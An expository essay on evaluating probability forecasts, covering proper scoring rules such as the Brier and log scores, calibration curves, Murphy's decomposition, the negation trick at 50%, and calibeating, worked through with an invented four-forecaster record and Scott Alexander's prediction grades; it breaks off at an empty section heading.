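# Scoring forecasts without an agreed reference rate: proper scoring rules, calibration and boldness

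## What a forecasting record contains, and what a reference rate adds

A probability forecast is a number giving the chance that a future event will happen. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain every day. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) point out in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that oncologists also make them for a patient's survival past a certain date, and banks for the chance that a borrower defaults. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, since such events should fail to happen about three times in ten. Statisticians and meteorologists have devised several measures of a forecaster's record since Glenn Brier published his in 1950, and they do not all reward the same thing.

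In 2020 Rafael Harth set two forecasts side by side that show where the trouble starts. One gave a 50% chance that a coin would land heads. The other gave a 50% chance that Tesla's share price would end the year between 512 and 514 dollars. Suppose both come true. On paper the two forecasters have done the same thing: each said 50%, and each event happened. Yet nobody would think anything of the coin, while the Tesla forecast would turn heads, because a window two dollars wide is a sliver of the range in which the price might have ended up. (It would not prove much by itself. Someone who names a narrow window every year will hit one eventually.)

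### Two numbers in the record, and a third from outside

A forecasting record is a list of pairs (p, y), one for each settled question, where p is the probability the forecaster stated and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A question is settled once somebody has determined y. The coin question and the Tesla question both contribute the pair (0.5, 1), so any formula that takes only p and y as inputs has to return the same number for both.

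Some statisticians think a forecaster should be tested using only the forecasts and the outcomes. *Prequential probability* (2009) follows this principle, which comes from Philip Dawid, and ignores the method that produced the forecasts. Such a test gives the coin and Tesla examples equal scores, because they differ in how likely each event looked to everybody else, which the test doesn't consider.

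The reference rate, written b, is the probability against which one compares the forecast. It might come from a past frequency, a market price or common opinion. For the coin, b is 0.5. Nobody can give an exact figure for Tesla, but 0.02 will do as an illustration. Harth calls the gap between p and b boldness. The coin forecast has none, and the Tesla forecast has a great deal.

A reference rate is roughly the probability a sensible person would have given without the forecaster's help. If someone had excellent private grounds for putting Tesla's narrow window at 50%, the reference rate b would still be 0.02, and the gap between the two would be the reason to listen to that person. The reference rate is different from the event's true probability, which nobody observes. Lai and colleagues treat each outcome as a draw from an "actual but unknown" probability, and much of their paper is about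 estimating a forecaster's distance from that probability when only the outcomes are visible. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls a forecaster who knows the true probabilities the "savant" and notes that the savant is fictional.

This notation assumes a question precise enough to settle, but real questions often aren't. In April 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander put 20% on the claim that scientists would end up finding hydroxychloroquine "significantly effective" against Covid. Another forecaster, Bucky, put 60% on the same claim in *2020 predictions* (2020). Part of the gap arose because they read "significantly" differently, and so were forecasting different events. Bucky reasoned that a large pooled analysis might reach statistical significance without showing much benefit to patients, and would have been closer to Alexander if the question had been about that benefit.

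A reference rate also depends on how the question is worded. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that may have a tiny chance of causing harm in a single interaction but a large chance of causing harm at least once during the year. If the risk is one in 10,000 per conversation, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 independent conversations is about 63%. Both figures are correct, but a forecast of 30% is far above the first and well below the second.

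### Three purposes of a score

A score turns a record into a single number, which people want for different reasons that are easy to confuse. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) quotes a 1976 passage in which Matheson and Winkler distinguish two uses of a scoring rule. It can encourage the person stating the probabilities to be careful and honest, and it can measure the "goodness" of the probabilities afterwards. Measuring "goodness" can mean finding out which of several forecasters did best or whether a single record is any good.

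A forecaster who privately believes an event has a 70% chance may be tempted to say 95% to sound authoritative, or 50% to avoid blame. Brier's rule removes the temptation to misreport her belief. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) put it in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the rule gives her an incentive to state her most accurate estimate. The incentive depends on the score she expects before the outcome is known, so it can work on a single forecaster with no rivals or audience.

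*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), which designs a marketplace where a buyer pays for predictions, uses the same scoring rule to rank forecasters for rewards and to keep their reports honest. These aims can conflict, because the best forecast for winning can depend on how rivals are doing. MacKay gives an example from the mathematics department at York, which runs a tournament on international football. Everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. If only first place earns a prize, players just behind the leader do well to exaggerate their forecasts near the end. MacKay was leading with a few games left and did the reverse, making his forecasts more cautious so that he could not lose. They turned out to be almost exactly the probabilities inferred from the bookmakers' odds, which the player in second place, his head of department, had been submitting all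 along.

So a score that rewards honest reports when payment is proportional to it may not reward them when only the ranking counts. The ranking also doesn't establish who is the better forecaster. MacKay won that tournament by 0.002, but he would want a margin of about 0.02 before calling the winner almost certainly the best, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

Every player in the York tournament forecast the same matches, which made their forecasts easier to compare. Bucky's exercise had the same advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, where Alexander later graded the answers, records that Zvi and Bucky had both answered his list of questions, Zvi after seeing Alexander's numbers and Bucky without seeing them. All three faced the same questions, so they faced the same sources of difficulty.

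Forecasters' scores aren't comparable when they answered different questions. Brier's score is the average of (p − y)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a person who says 10% every morning will average 0.09. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a person who says 50% every morning will average 0.25. Both know only the local climate, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from where they live. MacKay uses two such places as his example and sees no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events.

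An outsider judging a single record is in a worse position still, since there may be no second forecaster to compare it with. In an essay in the Metaculus Journal, published by a forecasting platform, King Odysseus is wondering whether to consult the oracle of Delphi. His maid tells him that the oracle has a Brier score of 0.085, and he asks what that means and whether the questions were perhaps all easy. He is right to ask, because 0.085 is barely better than the score of the person in the dry town who says 10% every morning. By the essay's calculation, even an ideal forecaster who knew every true probability would average 0.085 only if those probabilities were fairly far from 50%. If they were all the same, they would have to be about 9.4% or about 90.6%. The score is therefore compatible with a superb oracle or one that has only read a table of past frequencies.

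More data helps an outsider judge forecasters less than one would hope. Lewis (2020), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, tried to assess forecasters on the site Good Judgement Open and found the task much harder than it sounds, even with a fairly long track record to review, because every natural measure can be distorted or gamed.

People often disagree about the reference rate b, so it matters which of these purposes need it. If a score can keep forecasters honest without b, disagreement over b doesn't affect their incentive to be honest. Likewise, if a score can rank forecasters without b, the disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. But if an outsider needs b to judge a record, two outsiders with different views of what was likely beforehand can reach opposite verdicts on the same record without either making an arithmetic mistake.

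Reference rates are especially hard to find for forecasts about AI. Some of the events that matter, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, have no past frequency because they have not happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, describe the same problem with artificial general intelligence, which would be a one-time event and for which no forecast had settled when they wrote. Where a history exists, it quickly becomes outdated. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. There are also few settled questions. By September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022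 tournament on existential risk had known outcomes, and the next set will not settle until 2030.

### Twenty questions and four forecasters

With a small invented record, readers can check by hand what each measure rewards. The record has 20 settled questions. Ten have a reference rate of 10%, and 4 of those events happen. The other ten have a reference rate of 50%, and 5 happen. Four forecasters, A to D, state a probability for every question before any of them settles.

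| | Reference rate b | Events that happened | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten questions | 10% | 4 of 10 | 10% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Other ten questions | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

A repeats the reference rate on every question. B always gives 50%, like the "naive forecaster" of the Metaculus essay, who reasons that an event either happens or it doesn't. C always gives 45%. D gives four times the reference rate on the first ten questions and matches it on the second ten.

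Twenty questions are far too few to show that anyone has skill, and the right probability for the first ten is itself open to dispute. If it was 10% for each, and the events were independent, we would expect one of them to happen, and the chance of four or more would be only about 1.3%. So either something unusual happened or 10% was too low from the start. A reader who already thought 40% was the obvious figure for those ten questions would say that D repeated what everyone knew and that A took the risk.

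## Proper scoring rules: what they reward and what they leave unsaid

Two readers who disagree about whether A or D took the risk can still agree on which of them did better, provided both accept the Brier score. D said 40% on ten questions, four of which settled yes. Each of those four costs D (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and each of the other six costs 0.4² = 0.16, which comes to 2.4. The second ten questions, at 50%, cost 0.25 apiece, or 2.5 together. Dividing the total of 4.9 by twenty gives 0.245. The same sum for all four forecasters gives:

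| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |

Lower scores are better, so D ranks first and A last. The scores don't use the reference rate b, so nobody has to decide what it should have been. A, who forecast b on every question, scored worse than B, who forecast 50% every time.

It is unclear whether D's 0.245 is a good score. It is only 0.005 better than the score B got by always forecasting 50%, but nobody who gave a single number to each group of ten could have done better, because D's forecasts of 40% and 50% matched the share of events that happened in each group. How much a more skilled forecaster could have improved on D's score depends on how predictable the events were.

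### Why the honest number scores best

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from any other report.

Suppose she believes an event has probability q and reports p. She expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² otherwise, so her expected Brier score is

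q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term. The second term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The same line shows why 0.245 is hard to interpret. If q is the event's actual probability instead of her belief, even a forecaster who knew q would lose q(1 − q) on average. This term explains why the person in the dry town scored so much better than the one in the rainier town. It is the same for everyone who answers the same question, so it cancels when we compare their expected scores. The Brier score can therefore rank A to D without a reference rate, but an outsider may still be unsure how good any one of the four scores is.

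The incentive to be honest is also weaker than it sounds. Someone who believes 70% but reports 75% expects to lose only 0.0025 per question.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expected score with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score is therefore highest only when p equals q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

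A simpler rule would set the score equal to the probability given to the outcome, so that 80% earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tests this rule on a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% earns 0.72 on average, while one who reports 5% earns 0.80. Under the log score, the honest 17% forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% forecast. The simple rule fails because, if q is the true probability and p is the reported one, the expected score is (1 − q) + p(2q − 1). This is a straight line in p, which is highest at one of its ends, so the best report is always 0% or 100%.

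This rule is easy to adopt by accident, because measuring the average distance |p − y| between forecast and outcome seems sensible and amounts to the same rule, except that lower scores are better. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) uses it as its example of an improper score. On the twenty invented questions, it reverses part of the ranking. A comes first with an average distance of 0.46, followed by D with 0.49, C with 0.495 and B with 0.50. A forecaster who had said 0% on the first ten questions and 50% on the rest would have beaten them all with 0.45, despite giving 0% to four events that happened.

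The hit rate, the share of forecasts in which the outcome rated more likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same hit rate whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%, so misstating her confidence within this range neither raises nor lowers her expected score.

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that propriety matters as a test of consistency even when the forecaster is a weather model, which has no incentive to misreport. Under an improper rule, a forecast p can have a better expected score than q even when the expectation is calculated using q. Someone who used such a rule to choose between models could therefore prefer the wrong one. Their argument doesn't require events to have "true" probabilities, and a person can check whether a rule is proper before collecting any data.

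Like a prize for first place, a bonus that starts at some threshold can spoil a proper rule. MacKay notes that it gives a weather forecaster a reason to gamble. Metaculus faced a subtler version of this problem with questions that can settle yes at any time but no only at the end, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The site averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If the average stopped on the day of the landing, early forecasts would count for more when the answer was yes.

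For example, suppose a question is open for two months about an event that will happen at the end of the first month or not at all, and a forecaster gives it a 20% chance. Her first-month forecast makes up her whole score if the event happens but only half if it doesn't, so she gets the best expected score by reporting 33% that month instead of 20%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging scores up to the scheduled closing date, counting any days after the question resolves as zero.

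### One curve behind every proper rule

In 1952, two years after Brier published his rule, the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the log score. Bröcker and Smith recount that he even suggested varying the funding of Britain's Met Office with its log score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the computer scientist John McCarthy was the first to state the idea of propriety clearly, in 1956. He also worked out what all proper rules have in common, a result that Leonard Savage developed in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) later gave the result a rigorous form that also covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

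For yes-or-no questions, and with signs chosen so that higher is better, the result is that every proper rule (leaving aside a few with infinite scores in odd places) has the form

S(p, y) = G(p) + (y − p)G′(p),

where G is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and G′(p) is its slope at p.

The formula is easier to follow as a drawing of the bowl over the interval from 0 to 1. A forecast of p corresponds to the straight line that touches the bowl at p. The forecaster's score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is q, her expected score is therefore the line's height at q. A bowl never dips below the lines that touch it, so the most she can expect is the bowl's height at q, which she gets by reporting q. If the bowl has no straight stretches or corners, every other report has a lower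 expected score.

The converse also holds. Under any scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against q. If the rule is proper, the expected score of an honest report at each q equals the highest of these lines. The maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex, so the expected score from honest reporting is a bowl-shaped function of q.

The Brier score, with its sign reversed, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). The log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Any other convex function gives another proper rule, so there are infinitely many, and propriety alone is no reason to prefer one over another.

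### When proper rules disagree

The choice of scoring rule doesn't change the order of A to D, since the log score also puts D first, then C, B and A. But it can in other cases. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster always says 99% while another always says 80%.

| | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Total log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.098 | −4.70 |
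| Always 80% | 0.100 | −3.62 |

The first forecaster wins on the Brier score and loses on the log score. The frequency was 90%, so the first forecaster was nine points too high and the second ten points too low. The Brier score depends only on the size of the error, while the log score also depends on where on the probability scale it falls. As MacKay explains, the expected penalty for a small error is about half the second derivative of G times the square of the error. That second derivative is 2 everywhere for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%, so the log score penalizes a small error near 99% about 25 times as much as one of the same size near 50%.

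A 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, connects these weights to the people who use forecasts. Suppose someone acts only if the forecast is above a threshold t, such as a surgeon who operates only when she is more than 95% sure of the diagnosis. Her loss is t if she acts needlessly and 1 − t if she wrongly fails to act. A high threshold therefore means that a needless operation is much worse for her than a missed one. Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, a proper score is the total loss across a population of such users, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives a threshold of t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so users with thresholds near 0 or 1 count far more than those in the middle.

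In the example, the two forecasters lead to different actions only for users whose threshold t lies between 80% and 99%. Users who follow the 99% forecaster act all ten times and are wrong once, for a total loss of t. Users who follow the 80% forecaster never act and miss nine events, for a total loss of 9(1 − t). The 99% forecaster therefore serves users better when t is below 90%, and the 80% forecaster does when t is above it. If all thresholds are weighted equally, the 99% forecaster does slightly better overall. The log score gives more weight to the thresholds between 90% and 99%, which favors the 80% forecaster.

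Choosing a rule therefore means deciding whose mistakes matter. More data won't remove that choice, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of outcomes. They see no alternative to picking the rule for the purpose at hand.

The choice between the Brier and log scores matters most for rare events. A forecaster who says 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time is out by a factor of ten, but loses only about 0.00008 per question on the Brier score. On the log score she loses 0.014, roughly what she would lose by giving a fair coin a 42% chance of heads. Someone who cares about rare disasters therefore has good reason to prefer the log score, but it lets a single answer outweigh all the others. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't,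 and a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity. MacKay's department switched to log scores after 2014, and some players bet everything near the end and finished on minus infinity. Metaculus prevents infinite losses by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Proper scoring rules can also treat yes and no differently. MacKay describes one for earthquakes that pays a forecaster who reports probability p an amount 1 − p whatever happens, and adds ln p, which is negative, if there is an earthquake. She still maximizes her expected pay by reporting the probability she believes. If she raises her forecast from one in a million to one in ten, she loses about a tenth of her pay when there is no earthquake, but her penalty if there is one falls from 13.8 to 2.3.

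### Telling a better forecaster from a luckier one

D's lead over B is 0.005, and chance could easily have produced it. MacKay shows that when two people answer the same N questions, the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square difference between their forecasts. For B and D, who differ by ten points on half the questions, this limit is about 0.016, three times D's lead. D's lead over A is much larger, at 0.045, but A and D also disagree more, and their limit is about 0.047.

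This is consistent with the 1.3% chance, worked out earlier, of four or more of the first ten events happening if each had a 10% chance, because the two calculations test different claims. The 1.3% is evidence against A having been exactly right. If the right figure had been 25%, midway between A's 10% and D's 40%, A and D would have been equally wrong, and four or more events would happen about 22% of the time. So the record gives good reason to doubt 10%, but only a weak reason to think that 40% was closer.

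Longer records help identify the better forecaster, though slowly. MacKay imagines events that all have a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off. Over 100 questions, the forecaster has a 16% chance of beating the savant, who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, that chance falls to 2%.

These calculations assume that someone fixes the number of questions in advance and checks the result once. People following a tournament check whenever a question settles, and they may declare a winner as soon as the gap seems large. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average difference at each check, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of checks. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, Choe and Ramdas found that the ordinary interval missed at some point far more than 5% of the time.

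Their method stays valid however often one checks the scores and whenever one stops. It can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets each round against the claim that the first forecaster has been no better on average than the second. If the claim is true, she can't expect to make money no matter when she stops, and the chance that her money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the claim. The same mathematics gives an interval around the average score difference after each round. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average difference up to that point.

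Choe and Ramdas applied this to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing betting odds with forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The odds did better by somewhere between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score, and the imaginary gambler turned one unit into nearly 3,000. Ten years of games were enough to establish this tiny difference beyond reasonable doubt. By comparison, the odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.007 to 0.011.

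A method that allows constant checking gives wider intervals. One version with a simple formula would give a margin of about 1.5 either way after twenty questions like the invented ones, although two Brier scores can't differ by more than 1. Tighter versions exist. The method also works only with scores that have a limited range, which the log score lacks, and cutting off the log score's worst values makes it improper. The result describes only past performance. Choe and Ramdas don't assume that the future will resemble the past, so a reader who expects the winner to keep winning has to add that assumption.

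Dependence between questions is a more serious problem for most tournaments. MacKay's √N rule applies to independent questions, but fifty questions about the fifty states in a presidential election may all depend on one polling error. If 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 27 independent questions. For two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the score gap rises from 0.01 to about 0.019. The margin of 0.02 that MacKay would require after 100 questions is then about one standard deviation instead of two. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments for this sort of reason, and it describes its prize scheme as "essentially proper" only when there are enough independent questions.

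Choe and Ramdas don't assume that outcomes are independent, but their main method requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast is due, so that forecasters can learn from it. When people forecast several rounds ahead, one surprise can spoil many forecasts before anyone can revise them. For that case, Choe and Ramdas offer weaker tests and describe a running interval as an unsolved problem. This applies to A to D, who all gave their twenty forecasts before any question had settled.

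## Calibration curves and the puzzle of 50% forecasts

A calibration curve shows whether events happened about as often as a forecaster said they would. A Brier score doesn't distinguish a mismatch of this kind from her other mistakes. To draw the curve, we group settled questions by stated probability and plot the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, meaning that 70% of the events she put at 70% happened, and so on. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than she said.

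Scott Alexander has graded his own forecasts this way every year since 2014. For his *2020 predictions* he first turned round every forecast below 50%, so that a 10% chance of an event became a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen. Leaving out a few forecasts at 95%, his record was:

| Stated probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 of 9 | 8 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 14 of 22 | 16 of 19 |
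| Share | 22% | 50% | 71% | 64% | 84% |

Every point except the one at 70% falls below the diagonal, and Alexander concluded that he had been overconfident.

The groups are small, though. If the n events in a group are independent and each has probability p, the share that happens has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For nine forecasts at 50%, that is about 17 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer right about 9% of the time. She would get 14 or fewer right out of 22 at 80% about 6% of the time. Alexander's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* reports 7 right out of 13 at 50% for the next year. The two-year total of 9 out of 22 is well within the range of luck. At 60%, he was right half the time in both years, for a total of 19 out of 38. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about one time in seven. Reducing the standard deviation to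 five points takes 100 forecasts at 50%, or 36 at 90%.

Those figures assume the forecasts were independent, which was plainly false in 2020. Alexander traced most of his mistakes to expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and failing to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times* and its aftermath. In partial defense, he argued that someone who knows that strange years come now and then, but not when, should look slightly underconfident in ordinary years and badly overconfident in strange ones. He had been 4% underconfident in 2019 and was about 10% overconfident in 2020. The defense may be right, but testing it would take many years of forecasts, because whether a year is strange affects all of that year's questions together.

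The choice of groups can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster says 10% for events that happen 20% of the time and, equally often, 90% for events that always happen. All her forecasts are ten points too low. If her 10% forecasts are restated as 90% forecasts that the events won't happen, as Alexander did with his, they come true 80% of the time. Pooled with her original 90% forecasts, they form a group that comes true exactly 90% of the time.

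### Splitting the Brier score in three

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how calibration fits inside the Brier score. Take one group of questions that all received the forecast p, and let f be the share of them that happened. Since y is always 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the average of (p − y)² over the group is

p² − 2pf + f = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

This is the formula for the expected Brier score from the previous section, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Now let F be the share of events that happened in the whole record. If we average over the groups, weighting each by its size, f(1 − f) comes to F(1 − F) minus the average of (f − F)². So

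Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − F)² + F(1 − F).

The first term is the calibration error, the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. The second is resolution, which is large when events happened at very different rates across the forecaster's groups. It is subtracted because it improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the events happened. It accounts for the whole difference between the scores in the dry town and the rainier one.

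In the invented record 9 of the 20 events happened, so F is 0.45 and uncertainty is 0.2475 for everybody.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.290 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.250 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| D | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.245 |

C gave each of twenty events a 45% chance, and 45% of them happened. C's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but because they were all the same, they wouldn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for.

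A has the worst score and calibration, but the same resolution as D because both sorted the questions into the same two groups. A's only fault was forecasting 10% for the first group. Replacing that with 40% would have given A exactly D's record, but nobody could have known to make that change until the questions settled.

Luck could easily account for all the smaller entries in the table. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 50% on twenty independent questions would have a calibration error of 0.0125 on average, five times B's. If we split the same twenty questions into two halves at random, the resolution would average about 0.013, also five times that of A and D. Small groups inflate both terms. If no two forecasts are the same, every group holds one question, so the calibration error equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty for any forecaster.

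Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same split for every strictly proper rule, replacing the Brier score's squared distances with that rule's own measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. He also makes precise the idea that one forecaster can know more than another. A is "sufficient" for C if someone who saw only A's forecasts could produce imitations of C's, using random draws if necessary, that were related to the outcomes in the same way as the originals. A's resolution is then at least as high as C's under every strictly proper rule. Here A is sufficient for C because anyone can imitate C by always saying 45%, but A's forecasts can't be imitated from C's, even with random draws. This ordering is unusual in not depending on the choice of rule, but it covers only some pairs of forecasters, because often neither can be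 imitated from the other.

### Why half of any list can come true

When Alexander introduced his 2019 results, he asked readers not to complain "that 50% predictions don't mean anything; I know this is true" (reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2020). He kept making them because he was sometimes unsure. His readers have argued about this concession nearly every year since.

A 50% chance that something happens is also a 50% chance that it doesn't. One of Alexander's nine forecasts at 50% was that Donald Trump would win re-election, and it counted as a miss. Had he written that Trump would not win, also at 50%, he would have expressed the same belief and scored a hit, raising the group's total from 2 to 3 out of 9. The 50% group contains only 9 of the 87 forecasts in his table but contributes about 46% of the total calibration error. Rewording the Trump forecast alone would cut that total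 from 0.017 to 0.012.

B said 50% on all 20 questions, and 9 of the events happened. Rewording one question that settled no to state the opposite makes 10 of the 20 statements true, so B is perfectly calibrated. Rewording all eleven that settled no makes every statement true, which gives B a calibration error of 0.25, the worst possible for someone who always says 50%. The Brier score stays at 0.25 throughout because the uncertainty term changes by the same amount as the calibration error, in the opposite direction.

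Nobody can reword questions after seeing the answers, of course. But a forecaster can get the same benefit beforehand by tossing a coin for each statement and negating it if the coin lands heads. If the original statement has probability r, the chance that the final version is true is

½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. Take the Tesla forecast from the start, and suppose someone names an equally narrow price window for each of 100 companies and gives every one a 50% chance. About two come true, which is dreadful calibration. If she negates a random fifty of them first, about one of the remaining fifty windows comes true along with about 49 of the negations, and her 50% group looks perfect.

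The trick is more limited at other probabilities. If statements are each true with probability r and someone negates a share x of them, the fraction that comes true is r(1 − x) + (1 − r)x, which always lies between r and 1 − r. Someone with a list of statements that are 80% likely can negate one in six and have 70% of them come true, but she can't reach 90%. She also has to know that the statements are 80% likely to get the 70% right, and 50% is the only probability at which the method works for a person who knows nothing.

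Tossing a coin also nearly works for forecasts near 50%. If she labels the same coin-tossed statements 51%, she is wrong by one percentage point, and the standard deviation of her result would not fall to one point until she had answered about 2,500 questions. At 60%, a hundred questions would usually be enough to raise suspicion.

So good calibration at 50% is no evidence of knowledge unless something fixed the wording in advance. A convention can do that. Someone who always states the more specific possibility, and whose 50% forecasts then come true 10% of the time, has learned that she gives too much credit to specific possibilities. (Harth's version is to state whichever side she rates above the reference rate, which of course requires a reference rate.)

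A 50% forecast can still carry information. In the spring of 2020, Alexander gave a 10% chance to fewer than 100,000 American deaths from coronavirus by the end of the year, 50% to fewer than 300,000, and 90% to fewer than 3 million. A hospital planner learns as much from the middle forecast as from the other two, and perhaps more. A 50% forecast can also be badly wrong, as the hundred price windows show. The forecaster who gave each window 50% averages 0.25 on the Brier score, while someone who said 2% for every window would have averaged about 0.02. Negating half of her statements by coin toss repairs her calibration but doesn't change her score.

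### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster who uses the whole scale, not just 50%, and stays on the diagonal need not know anything about what will happen. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee that her calibration error shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the outcomes. Foster and Hart (2026) call this result surprising in *Proper Calibeating*.

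The forecaster has to randomize, because an opponent who knew a fixed rule could make the event happen whenever she was about to say less than 50% and prevent it whenever she was about to say 50% or more. Her forecasts would then be miscalibrated at every probability she used. An opponent who must choose before she makes the random draw can't do this.

One method restricts the forecaster to a grid of probabilities, say in steps of ten points. Suppose she has said 40% ten times and the event happened five times, one more than expected. She has also said 50% twelve times and the event happened five times, one fewer than expected. She now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If the event happens, the accumulated error grows if she said 40% and shrinks if she said 50%. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. On average the two nearly cancel, whatever the opponent chose. When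 the accumulated errors are unequal, she picks the forecast with the smaller error more often. She can always find either a forecast with no accumulated error or a neighboring pair like this one, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between. A finer grid brings her as close to perfect calibration as she likes.

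A forecaster can do all this without knowing what the event is, but must learn each outcome before making the next forecast, as a daily weather forecaster does and A to D did not. A good calibration curve is therefore harder to fake on a one-off list of questions than in a long daily series, except at 50%.

Foster and Hart had already asked in 2023 how to use this on somebody else's forecasts, and they call their answer "calibeating". It starts with a reference forecaster, such as A, whose numbers may be badly off but whose groups help separate likely events from unlikely ones. Whenever A gives a number, the method forecasts the share of past occasions with that number on which the event happened. After enough questions, this achieves a Brier score as good as A's would have been with the calibration error removed, which for A's twenty questions is 0.290 − 0.045 = 0.245, the same as D's. The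 shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln t)/t after t forecasts. At t = 20 that ratio is still 0.15, far more than the 0.045 difference between A's and D's scores. The method also adds no expertise, because all the useful sorting comes from A.

In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart examine whether these guarantees still hold under other scoring rules. The calibration guarantee holds for any proper rule with bounded scores, because the calibration error under such a rule is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration error, and so goes to zero whenever the Brier error does. Calibeating does not always carry over. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other on the Brier score but not on the spherical score, a bounded rule that divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Both forecasters have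 zero calibration error under either rule, but whose groups are more useful depends on the rule, much as the ranking of the forecasters who always said 99% and 80% depended on whether the Brier or log score was used.

The fix is to group past questions by both the reference forecaster's number and one's own. A randomized method that does this calibeats under every bounded proper rule at once. The simple look-up method is enough for rules whose penalties change smoothly with the forecast. These results don't cover the log score, which is unbounded, but Foster and Hart had earlier adapted the look-up method to it.

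Their paper also gives the best argument for still caring about calibration. Suppose someone acts on each forecast as if it were the true probability, like the surgeon who operates above 95%. Afterwards she can ask whether she would have done better by responding differently to every forecast of, say, 70%. Her average regret over not having done so is exactly the calibration error, measured with the scoring rule that her own costs and benefits define. If the forecasts are calibrated, she therefore loses nothing in the long run by taking them at face value, and this holds for every user with bounded stakes. Calibrated forecasts may still not help her much. A user of C's forecasts would have had no such regret but would have treated all twenty questions alike.

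### Seidenfeld's objections

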